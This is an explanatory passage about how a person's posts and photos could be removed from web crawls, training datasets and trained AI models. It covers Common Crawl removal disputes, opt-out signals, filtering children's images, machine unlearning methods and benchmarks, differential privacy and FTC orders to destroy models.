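If nobody can delete anything from an archive, it is hard to see how half of its copies of some articles could have been removed. The percentages may have counted addresses that Common Crawl had hidden from its search tools, but that isn't what the lawyer wrote.

The search tools caused a second dispute. PPC Land reports that a search for The New York Times returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. Reisner found the same problem with more than 1,000 other website names, and at least one publisher had concluded from such a search that its content was gone. Skrenta replied that the tools are for efficient searching and can't confirm whether Common Crawl has removed an address. That may be accurate, but someone who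 can't program has no other easy way to check. If Common Crawl hid the page with Ana's forum post, she would see "no captures" and could reasonably believe that her post had been deleted.

The claim that deletion is impossible is also debatable. Common Crawl could, in principle, write a new file without the page and withdraw the old one. This would take work, and the new file would no longer match the index or the copies that researchers have cited, which is presumably what Skrenta means by breaking the files' integrity. Common Crawl therefore has a real reason to leave the files alone, but that reason is the work and instability involved rather than impossibility. An American trade body made a similar point in its legal letter of June 2026. According to Tobitt, the trade body alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying with removal requests and later said that the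 costs of technical problems had prevented it.

Publishers can join Common Crawl's opt-out registry, which includes more than 900 news websites under a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, another trade body. The Alliance's president, Danielle Coffey, nevertheless told MediaPost that Common Crawl was failing to remove content it had already taken. Common Crawl's announcement of the registry refers to publishers and content owners and describes a list of legal requests. It includes no separate procedure for a person who wrote one post at 14.

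Even complete deletion from the archive would leave the text in the training datasets that developers have already made from it. More than 50 of these datasets exist, including C4 and FineWeb, and users have downloaded them tens of millions of times.

Skrenta also told The Atlantic that people who don't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. That is a blunt but understandable answer to a newspaper. It doesn't apply to the siblings' photos, which a school and a parent published, and it is a harsh rule for a post someone wrote at 14.

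### Opt-outs and who can use them

An opt-out is a refusal that applies only if the person, or the site that holds the record, states it. Most opt-outs for AI training are offered to websites and copyright holders, so a person who only appears in a photo usually can't use them.

| Opt-out | Who can state it | Can Ana use it for the class photo? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Whoever runs the website | No, but she can ask the school |
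| Tag sent with an image | Whoever runs the server | No, but she can ask the school |
| Copyright reservation | The copyright holder | No, unless she holds the copyright |
| Do Not Train registry | Creators, for their own works | Not what it is for |
| Platform setting | The account holder | No, the school published the photo |
| Personal opt-out list | The person the data is about | Yes, if the developer offers one |

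The problem is clearest with robots.txt, a file on the school's server. A couple of lines in it are enough to tell a named crawler to stay out of a folder of photos, but Ana doesn't have access to the server. She can ask the school to add them, but the school may not know what a crawler is, and an outside company may run its website. Rui's parents might have the same difficulty if their blog is on a free platform that doesn't let users edit the file.

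Research on refusals has often started from data owners. *How do data owners say no?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies how refusals work in web-scraped datasets of images and text. The owner of Ana's class photo is probably a school photographer rather than Ana.

Site owners face a confusing choice. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, counts at least ten technical ways for publishers to refuse AI training. Different organisations proposed them within a short time, and the signals on one site don't always agree. In March 2026 the IPTC recommended thirteen techniques to publishers, and a school secretary is unlikely to apply them all correctly. When Common Crawl searched a sample of 19.7 million records from 2023 for one of these signals, it found 115, or about one in 171,000. More sites probably use it now.

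EU copyright law requires developers to respect certain machine-readable refusals, but only the rights holder can make them. Ana normally holds the copyright in her forum post because she wrote it. She still can't attach such a refusal to a page that the forum runs.

#### Why a refusal doesn't reach old copies

Like robots.txt, opt-out registries affect only later collection. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* reports that artists used Spawning to keep these images out of the new model's training data. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had already been trained.

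Most websites that refused AI crawlers did so too late to keep their pictures out of CommonPool. Its curators used crawls from 2014 to 2022, and websites didn't start using robots.txt to keep out AI developers until 2023. A later refusal may not prevent new downloads either, because the script that downloads CommonPool's pictures doesn't check robots.txt. If Ana's school had blocked all crawlers in 2024, a user who ran the script in 2025 could still have downloaded the class photo.

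By default, the script obeys a tag that a server can send with an individual picture. In Hong and colleagues' sample, this tag stopped about 51,000 downloads. A school that wanted the same protection would have to know about the tag and make sure its server sent it with every photo, so taking the photos down would be simpler.

The EDPB's draft would give some of these signals more force in the EU. It tells developers to leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. It also states that a missing robots.txt doesn't amount to consent. That matters for school websites, which may lack the file only because nobody thought to add one.

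The EDPB also suggests that developers could keep an opt-out list, which people could join even before any data is collected. To join, they would supply whatever identifies them on a particular website. For her forum post, Ana would have to give the developer her old pseudonym and say that it was hers. For the class photo, she could give her name and the page's address, but only if she knew the page existed. The draft presents the list as one possible safeguard and doesn't require developers to offer it.

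Settings on social media platforms have a similar limit, since only the account holder can change them. Ana could change the setting on her own account if she still had the password. If a parent posted the pictures, she would have to ask the parent to change the setting or delete them.

### Leaving children out from the start

Ana wouldn't have to do any of this if the curator had left her photo out in 2023. The EDPB advises excluding websites used mainly by minors, which takes little work because a curator can block a whole site at once. But many pictures of children are on sites for adults, and finding those takes software that can recognise children.

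Kireev and colleagues tested several ways of finding pictures of children among their hand-labelled images. One used Amazon's Rekognition, which estimates an age range for each face, and flagged a picture if the lower end of any range was below 18. Another asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, whether the caption referred to a child. The best result came from flagging every picture that either method flagged, which found 75.3% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the others.

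Suppose a curator has a million pictures of people, with the same share of children as in the test, 16.9%:

- pictures that show a child: 1,000,000 × 16.9% = 169,000
- found and removed: 169,000 × 75.3% ≈ 127,000
- missed: 169,000 − 127,000 ≈ 42,000
- other pictures removed by mistake: 831,000 × 8.2% ≈ 68,000

The curator removes about 195,000 pictures, roughly a third of which don't show a child. About 5% of the roughly 805,000 remaining pictures do show a child.

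A curator can miss fewer children by accepting that more adults will be flagged by mistake, or the reverse. The midpoint rule in the table flags a face only if the middle of its estimated age range is below 18.

| Method, per million pictures of people | Pictures of children missed | Other pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 91,000 | 27,000 |
| Faces only, midpoint rule | 66,000 | 21,000 |
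| Faces only, lower-end rule | 61,000 | 42,000 |
| Captions and faces, midpoint rule | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| Captions and faces, lower-end rule | 42,000 | 68,000 |

In the last step of the table, the software finds almost 5,000 more pictures of children but also removes nearly 22,000 more pictures of other people. That is a good trade if the aim is privacy, because the adults lose nothing by being left out and the developer only has to find other training data. But the adults removed by mistake are probably mostly young-looking, so the training data would include fewer pictures of such people.

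The software tends to miss a child when the face is hidden and the caption doesn't mention a child. It would probably catch Ana's class photo, which has twenty or thirty faces, because it needs to recognize only one of them as a child's. It would miss Rui if he was looking away from the camera and his parent wrote only "Sunday at the lake". The captions in this test were also unusually clean, so the same methods would probably do worse on a dataset like CommonPool. The test dates from 2025, though, and newer models that examine the whole picture should do better than software that looks only at faces.

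The researchers paid Amazon $12 to check 10,000 pictures. At that rate, checking all of CommonPool would cost about $15 million. Most academic groups could not afford that, but a large AI company could.

#### Blurring instead of removing

CommonPool's curators chose a milder option and blurred the faces. They trained models that match pictures with captions, once with blurred faces and once without. The two kinds performed about equally well on their tests, so visible faces added little to performance for this type of model. In the curators' own comparison, their software found 90.5% of faces. That is better than the child detectors did, partly because finding a face is easier than judging an age.

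Blurring is less suitable for an image generator, which would presumably learn to draw people with blurred faces.

Removing some personal information from training data can lead a model to memorise more of what is left, according to research cited by Hong and colleagues. If this also holds for pictures, a filter that removes three-quarters of the children could slightly raise the risk for the rest.

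#### What filtering does to a model

A model trained on few pictures of children will probably draw them badly, which is a loss for people who make picture books, school materials or leaflets for children's hospitals. The pictures of children left after filtering would also be unrepresentative, with too many showing them from behind or in the background.

Some developers and safety groups accept this loss because they hope a model that can't draw children can't produce abuse images either. When Kireev and colleagues published their benchmark, they knew of no dataset for testing whether such filtering works. A later study, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested it using a harmless substitute, pictures of a child wearing glasses. Even when only a small share of the pictures of children remained in the training data, the researchers could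 get the filtered model to produce the substitute with a few more attempts than usual. Someone who has the model's parameters can also train it further on pictures of children, which restores the ability even if the filter removed every such picture.

The researchers concluded that current filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps its model's parameters private, and none when it publishes them. They also found that filtering made the models worse at depicting things related to children, or changed those depictions.

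Filtering is therefore a weak defence against abuse images, but it does more for privacy. One remaining picture may be enough to help a model draw a child, but each picture the filter removes is one fewer record of a particular child. In the example above, the filter would keep 127,000 pictures out of the training data, and the people in them would have nothing to search for later. The people in the other 42,000 would still have to find their pictures themselves.

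## Removing a person from a trained model

If the curator deletes Ana's row and the developer deletes its own copy of her class photo, the parameters of the model the developer trained in 2023 stay the same, and people may still be using it. Researchers call the attempt to remove a record's effect from a trained model machine unlearning. Only retraining the model, or part of it, without the record fully guarantees removal. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing model and then test whether the adjustment worked, but this is difficult to test.

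### Training again without the record

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give a strict definition of success. Let D be the training data, r the record to remove, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if:

distribution of U(A(D), r) = distribution of A(D without r)

The left side describes the models that can result from training on everything and then unlearning the record, and the right side describes those that can result from never using it. The definition compares distributions because the parameters start at random values and the program shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data give different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires every possible model to be as likely as if the record had never been used, but it doesn't have to reproduce one particular model. Similarly, if the joker is taken out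 of a pack of cards and the pack is shuffled thoroughly, every order of the remaining cards is as likely as if the joker had never been there.

Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the finished model file, because the same parameters could have come from training with or without Ana's photo. She would have to trust the developer's records of how it trained the model, or an auditor who had checked them.

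The simplest exact method is to delete the person's record and retrain the model from random parameters. Doing this for one person is extremely expensive with a large model, but it costs almost nothing extra if the developer was already going to train a new model from scratch. Some new versions start from an older model's parameters, however, and these can still carry the record's influence.

#### Splitting the data to save work

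Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper exact method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer has to set it up before training begins:

1. Split the records at random into groups, called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without letting the models exchange anything.
3. Within each shard, add the data in smaller portions, called slices, and save a copy of the parameters before adding each one.
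4. To answer a question, put it to all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

If Ana asks for removal, the developer looks up which shard and slice contain her photo. The developer then loads the parameters saved just before that slice and retrains that shard's model from there without the photo. The other models never trained on it, so they can stay as they are.

Bourtoule and colleagues measure the cost as the number of records that the developer has to train on again. With N records, S shards and K requests, and leaving slices aside, the expected cost is:

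- one request at a time: (N/S + 1/(2S) − 1) × K − K²/(2S)
- all requests in one batch: N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

The first formula is roughly K × N/S, or one shard's worth of data per request. In the second, (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that none of the requests falls in a given shard. The developer retrains each affected shard once, however many requests fall in it.

If a dataset of a million records is split into 20 shards of 50,000, ten removal requests handled one at a time require retraining on about 500,000 records in total. If the developer collects all ten before retraining, they fall in about eight shards on average, and the total drops to about 401,000. The table adds a case with 60 requests and compares SISA with retraining an undivided model.

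| Records to train on again | 10 requests | 60 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, one request at a time | 10 million | 60 million |
| Ordinary model, one batch | 1 million | 1 million |
| SISA, one request at a time | 500,000 | 3 million |
| SISA, one batch | 401,000 | 954,000 |

With 60 requests in a batch, nearly every shard contains at least one of them, so SISA reduces retraining by only about 5%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the advantage in their experiments disappeared beyond roughly three requests per shard. Slices help a little more when requests arrive singly, cutting the average amount of retraining by up to a third. Batching requires less retraining, but Ana has to wait for the batch to fill, and under the GDPR a company normally has one month to act on a request, or three in complicated cases.

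SISA worked well on easy tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photos of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a dataset of photos of a thousand kinds of object, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each small model had seen too few examples of each object.

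The team reduced the loss to around two points on a similar task by starting from a model already trained on public pictures. This is little use to Ana, because her photo is among those pictures and the developer would have to retrain the starting model too.

SISA also can't be added to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Majority voting suits a model that picks one label from a list, but a chatbot or an image generator produces long, varied outputs. Running twenty large models for every answer would also be expensive. No leading chatbot appears to work this way.

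### Changing the finished model

Approximate unlearning relaxes the definition. The adjusted model only has to be hard to tell apart from a retrained one. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use a common version of this idea. For every set R of possible models:

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If they are small, someone who receives one of the two models can do little better than guess which one it is.

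Most practical methods come with no proof that ε is small. They continue training the model for a short time with a different goal, which in its plainest form is to minimise:

−a × (loss on the records to forget) + b × (loss on other records)

For Ana's forum post, the program runs an ordinary training step in reverse, changing the parameters to increase the loss, which is the model's error. In the same run, it trains normally on other text so that the model doesn't get worse at everything else. The values a and b set how much each part counts.

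With this method, the error on the post can keep rising without limit, and the model may lose the ability to write ordinary sentences as it does. A method called NPO weakens the push as the unwanted text becomes less likely. The balance between a and b also matters. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with NPO in which giving more weight to the other records at first improved both forgetting and general performance, but beyond a certain point made the model forget less.

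The same formula works for an image generator. The program would make the generator worse at estimating the noise in Ana's class photo. Because class photos look alike, the model would probably get worse at other class photos too, unless the developer included some among the records to keep. Another approach trains the model on wrong answers for the records to forget. One such method, SalUn, limits the damage by changing only the parameters that most affect how the model handles those records.

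#### Google's contest

In 2023 Google and several universities ran an unlearning contest for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 1,121 teams entered. The organisers had trained a model to estimate people's ages from photos of their faces. Entrants had to remove the influence of some of those people from the model in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

Most of the successful entries first damaged the model and then repaired it. Some reset whole layers of parameters or added random noise, then retrained the model on data from people who hadn't asked to be removed.

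To score an entry, the organisers ran it 512 times and compared the results with 512 models trained without the forgotten photos. For each of these photos, they looked at how confident the models were in the correct age, and searched for the simple rule that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones. If false positives and false negatives are equally common, the estimate is:

ε ≈ ln((1 − δ − error rate) ÷ error rate)

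When δ is practically zero, a rule that is wrong half the time gives ε = 0, which is perfect unlearning as far as this test can detect. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time gives ε = ln 9, or about 2.2.

A model can still estimate a person's age correctly after that person's data has been removed. The retrained models were right for 85.6% of the removed photos, because they had learned from other faces what people of different ages look like. When the organisers instead trained the original model further on the remaining photos, it was right for 93.6% of the removed ones, which suggests that it still retained information about some of the people in them.

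Several entries beat the published methods that Triantafillou and colleagues compared them with. But the entry that forgot best had removed 99% of the model's parameters and lost a lot of accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with their scoring. If a developer had to train hundreds of models to check that one had forgotten Ana, retraining a single model without her data would take far less computation.

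### Testing language models

TOFU, a widely used test of unlearning in language models, uses 200 fictional authors instead of real people, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers train a model on these pairs, use an unlearning method to remove some of the authors, and compare the result with a model never trained on those authors.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for forgetting a tenth of the material in TOFU, with the same amount of tuning for each. The table shows some of the scores, which run from 0 to 1.

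| Model | Forgetting | Resemblance to retrained model in detection tests | General performance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained without the records | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

GradDiff is the plain method in the formula above. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and RMU scrambles the model's internal signals when the model processes the text it should forget. GradDiff looks best by far on forgetting alone, but it forgets much more than it should. The retrained model scores only 0.31 because it can still rate some correct answers as plausible without having learned them. A model that does far worse than that on one person shows that somebody tried to remove that person. If a chatbot writes fluently about every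 pupil in Ana's year except her, readers can tell that somebody tried to remove her.

SimNPO comes close to the retrained model on forgetting and loses no general performance, but detection tests still distinguish the two fairly often. Dorna and colleagues also found that combining the scores in other ways gave very different rankings, so it would be unwise to call SimNPO the best method in general.

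Another test, MUSE, uses longer texts (BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books). It checks six things, including whether the model can still recite passages, still knows the facts in them, and has kept its other abilities. According to *FAME* (2025), which introduces a multilingual test with fictional actors, most methods in the original MUSE study removed only part of what the model had memorised and did considerable damage to the rest. *EvoMU* (2026) reports that several older methods made a model forget the Harry Potter books but badly harmed its knowledge of related pages it was meant to keep. Its own method preserved much more of that knowledge.

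Newer tests are designed to fix some weaknesses in earlier ones. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for not trying hard enough to recover the removed information, and for not asking harmless questions closely related to it. In Ana's case, for example, the model should still be able to answer a question about the history of her school.

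TOFU is also easier than her case because researchers add the invented authors in a short extra round of training at the end, whereas a scraped photo or post goes in during the main training, among billions of other records. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) gets closer to the real situation by trying to remove material that other researchers had planted during the main training of a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

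#### When removed knowledge comes back

Unlearned information often returns. Further training can bring it back, sometimes surprisingly quickly, and so can compressing the model to make it cheaper to run. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that private information can remain recoverable even if nobody changes the model afterward. How often this happens depends on the unlearning method and the test, so no single rate applies.

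Unlearning can be partly undone even when nobody is attacking the model. A developer might unlearn Ana's post in good faith in March, then undo some of that work without noticing in April by compressing the model to run on phones. Developers would have to repeat any test after every update, on the version people use.

### Three different aims

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from using the word for different aims. A developer may want to remove a record, to remove what the model has inferred from that record and others like it, or to stop the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one of these aims doesn't achieve the others.

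Even after a record is perfectly removed, a model can still produce something similar. A model trained without a particular phone number could still generate it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse, but it can draw a recognisable Mickey because people's own holiday photos include the character. Likewise, if a user supplies Ana's age and address, a model that has never trained on anything about her might correctly guess something about her health from what it learned about similar people.

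Blocking an output has the opposite limitation, because the information may still be in the parameters and affect other answers.

Retraining gives an exact result only after someone has decided which records count as Ana's. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's pictures should cover only those that show that person alone, or also family photos and pictures where they are in the background. Ana's class photo shows twenty or thirty other children, some of whom may be glad to have it in the training data.

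#### Replies since 2024

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept most of this and propose clearer terms. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of records, judged against a retrained model, and use another name for making a model refuse a question or answer it differently. By that standard, some popular benchmarks don't measure unlearning. RWKU, for instance, tests whether a model will still reveal facts about 200 famous people, but it has no retrained model for comparison, so it measures how well a developer has suppressed those answers.

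A company that tells Ana "We have unlearned your data" could mean that it retrained the model, adjusted it or put a filter in front of it. She could learn a good deal by asking what the company compared the result with.

Xu and colleagues think the usual definition is too narrow for current systems. An AI assistant may search the web, keep notes about its users and store summaries of documents, and a fact can survive in any of these after the developer removes it from the model. They want tests that cover the whole system and continue after updates. They also describe technical progress, including methods that train the model to resist attempts to recover the information, and edits to the internal features that represent a concept. None of the methods they compare lets the developer of a large chatbot prove that one person's record is gone.

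The EDPB's draft guidelines leave room for such a method if it can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data. Bogen and colleagues doubt that it will ever deliver full legal compliance. They are right about current methods and about broad aims such as removing every trace of a person. But their own argument allows that removing the data and retraining may be enough when the complaint is that a developer used someone's data without consent, even if the model can still infer things from other people's data. That fits Ana's complaint about the class photo quite well.

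### Three obstacles for Ana

Before the developer can make the model unlearn the class photo, it has to find the photo and any copies from other sites. It needs the picture itself because it can't raise the model's error on a photo it no longer has. A company that deleted its training data after use, which is otherwise good practice, might have to ask Ana to send the photo again.

A second obstacle is that the model may never have memorised the photo. If the photo left as faint a trace as the biographies that appeared only once in the Hubble experiments, the developer's tests could give practically the same results before and after unlearning. Neither she nor the developer could then show whether the procedure had worked. Unlearning could even create a new trace of her, because pushing up the error on a photo that the model barely retains could leave the model unusually bad at that photo.

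If Ana wants models to stop depicting children like her, no single deletion will help, because the models learned to depict such children from many children's photos.

### Blocking the output

Output suppression is the cheapest alternative. A company can filter users' questions or the model's answers, add hidden instructions, or train the model to refuse. A filter can start working the same day.

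In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Many people are called David Mayer, and the block affected all of them. A filter for Ana's name would also affect everyone who shares it, and it would miss descriptions such as "the girl on the left in the 2012 class photo". A filter that looks for her name together with her school would affect fewer people but miss more references to her.

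The filter also has to recognise what it is supposed to block. Bogen and colleagues point out that the company may therefore have to keep the information the person wants removed. The company would then hold Ana's name and school on a list of people who had asked for removal.

Search engines do something similar when they delist a page from the results for a person's name. Privacy World argues that the comparison is too favorable to AI companies, because a search engine can verifiably undo the harm for one person, while a model with a filter still contains the data. This slightly overstates the contrast, since a search engine may also keep the page in its index and only hide it. But hiding one link from searches for one name is a precise task with a result anyone can check, while nobody can list all the questions that might lead a chatbot to the same fact.

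For a model that anyone can download, a separate filter offers hardly any protection, because users can run the model without it.

Suppression suits Ana best if her complaint is about what a chatbot tells strangers. It may also be the only one of these remedies that covers facts the chatbot looks up online.

### Limiting every record in advance

Differential privacy takes a different approach. It limits how much any one record can affect the model in the first place, so that less depends on removing it later. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set R of possible models:

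Pr[A(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in R] + δ

Researchers adapted the definition of approximate unlearning from differential privacy, so the two look similar. But differential privacy compares a model trained with the record to one trained without it, and neither model has had anything removed after training.

At each training step, the program works out how much each record would change the parameters and reduces any change above a fixed maximum to that maximum. It then adds random noise to the total. Ana's photo can't change the parameters by more than the maximum at any step, and the noise hides whatever change it does make.

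Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025. Google called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy at that time. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, including one such sequence can make any given result at most about 7.4 times more likely, apart from the tiny allowance for δ. This is the worst case, and the effect is normally much smaller. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

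The guarantee weakens when a text appears more than once. For a text in four sequences, ε rises from 2 to 8, and e⁸ is nearly 3,000. A forum post quoted in one reply would still have reasonable protection, but this guarantee would give practically none to a news story about a missing child that was retold on hundreds of sites. Differential privacy therefore gives the most protection to people whose records a model was least likely to memorise anyway. It does give them a proof, which unlearning methods for large models don't.

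Differential privacy also doesn't amount to erasure. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that a forgotten record should have no influence at all, which would require ε and δ to be zero. A model that met that condition for every record couldn't learn anything from its data. Bogen and colleagues report that some researchers nevertheless argue that a person whose data is in a differentially private model doesn't need unlearning. That argument is convincing if Ana fears that a stranger could extract her post from the model, but it doesn't address her objection if she minds that the company used the post without asking.

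### Destroying the model

The most drastic remedy is to delete the whole model. American lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, the legal remedy that makes a company hand over profits it shouldn't have earned. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this remedy several times. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had built with its users' pictures.

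The first such order about children's data came in March 2022. It concerned WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its Kurbo weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app had collected personal information from children under 13 without properly informing their parents or getting parental consent, and that its sign-up process encouraged younger children to say they were at least 13. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms developed with it.

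In May 2023 Edmodo, an online platform for schools, agreed to a similar condition. It had to delete models and algorithms developed with children's information that it had collected without authorisation from a parent or school. In the same month, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant for too long and using them to improve its speech recognition. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain recordings and stop using them to train its algorithms, but it didn't have to destroy the models it had already trained.

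No FTC order appears to have required a company to destroy a large general-purpose model. In September 2025, the agency issued orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but these required only information about how their chatbots affect children.

Part of the reason is legal. In the children's cases, the companies had collected the data directly from young users. The US children's privacy rule usually doesn't cover a scraped class photo, so the FTC would have to rely on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. It would also have to show that unlawfully obtained data went into a particular model, which is much harder for a secret corpus of billions of records than for an app's own customer database.

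Deleting a general model also raises a problem of proportion. Kurbo's algorithms served one app. A general model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and many people and businesses use it for purposes unrelated to the unlawful data. Bogen and colleagues think that erasing an entire model because one person asked would probably stretch the EU's right to erasure too far. A regulator faced with millions of children's records would have a much stronger case, but would still have to explain why a fine or an order to retrain wasn't enough.

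Politics may also play a role. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the White House's plan to remove obstacles to AI. That order wasn't about training data, but the decision doesn't suggest that the FTC is eager to have a leading model destroyed. European authorities can also order deletion, but in their best-known case against a chatbot, Italy's regulator instead fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and a court later set the decision aside, as Xu and colleagues note.

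Deleting the model would remove everything it had retained about Ana without anyone having to find it, which no unlearning method can guarantee. But the company can delete only the copies it controls, not published parameters that other people have already downloaded.
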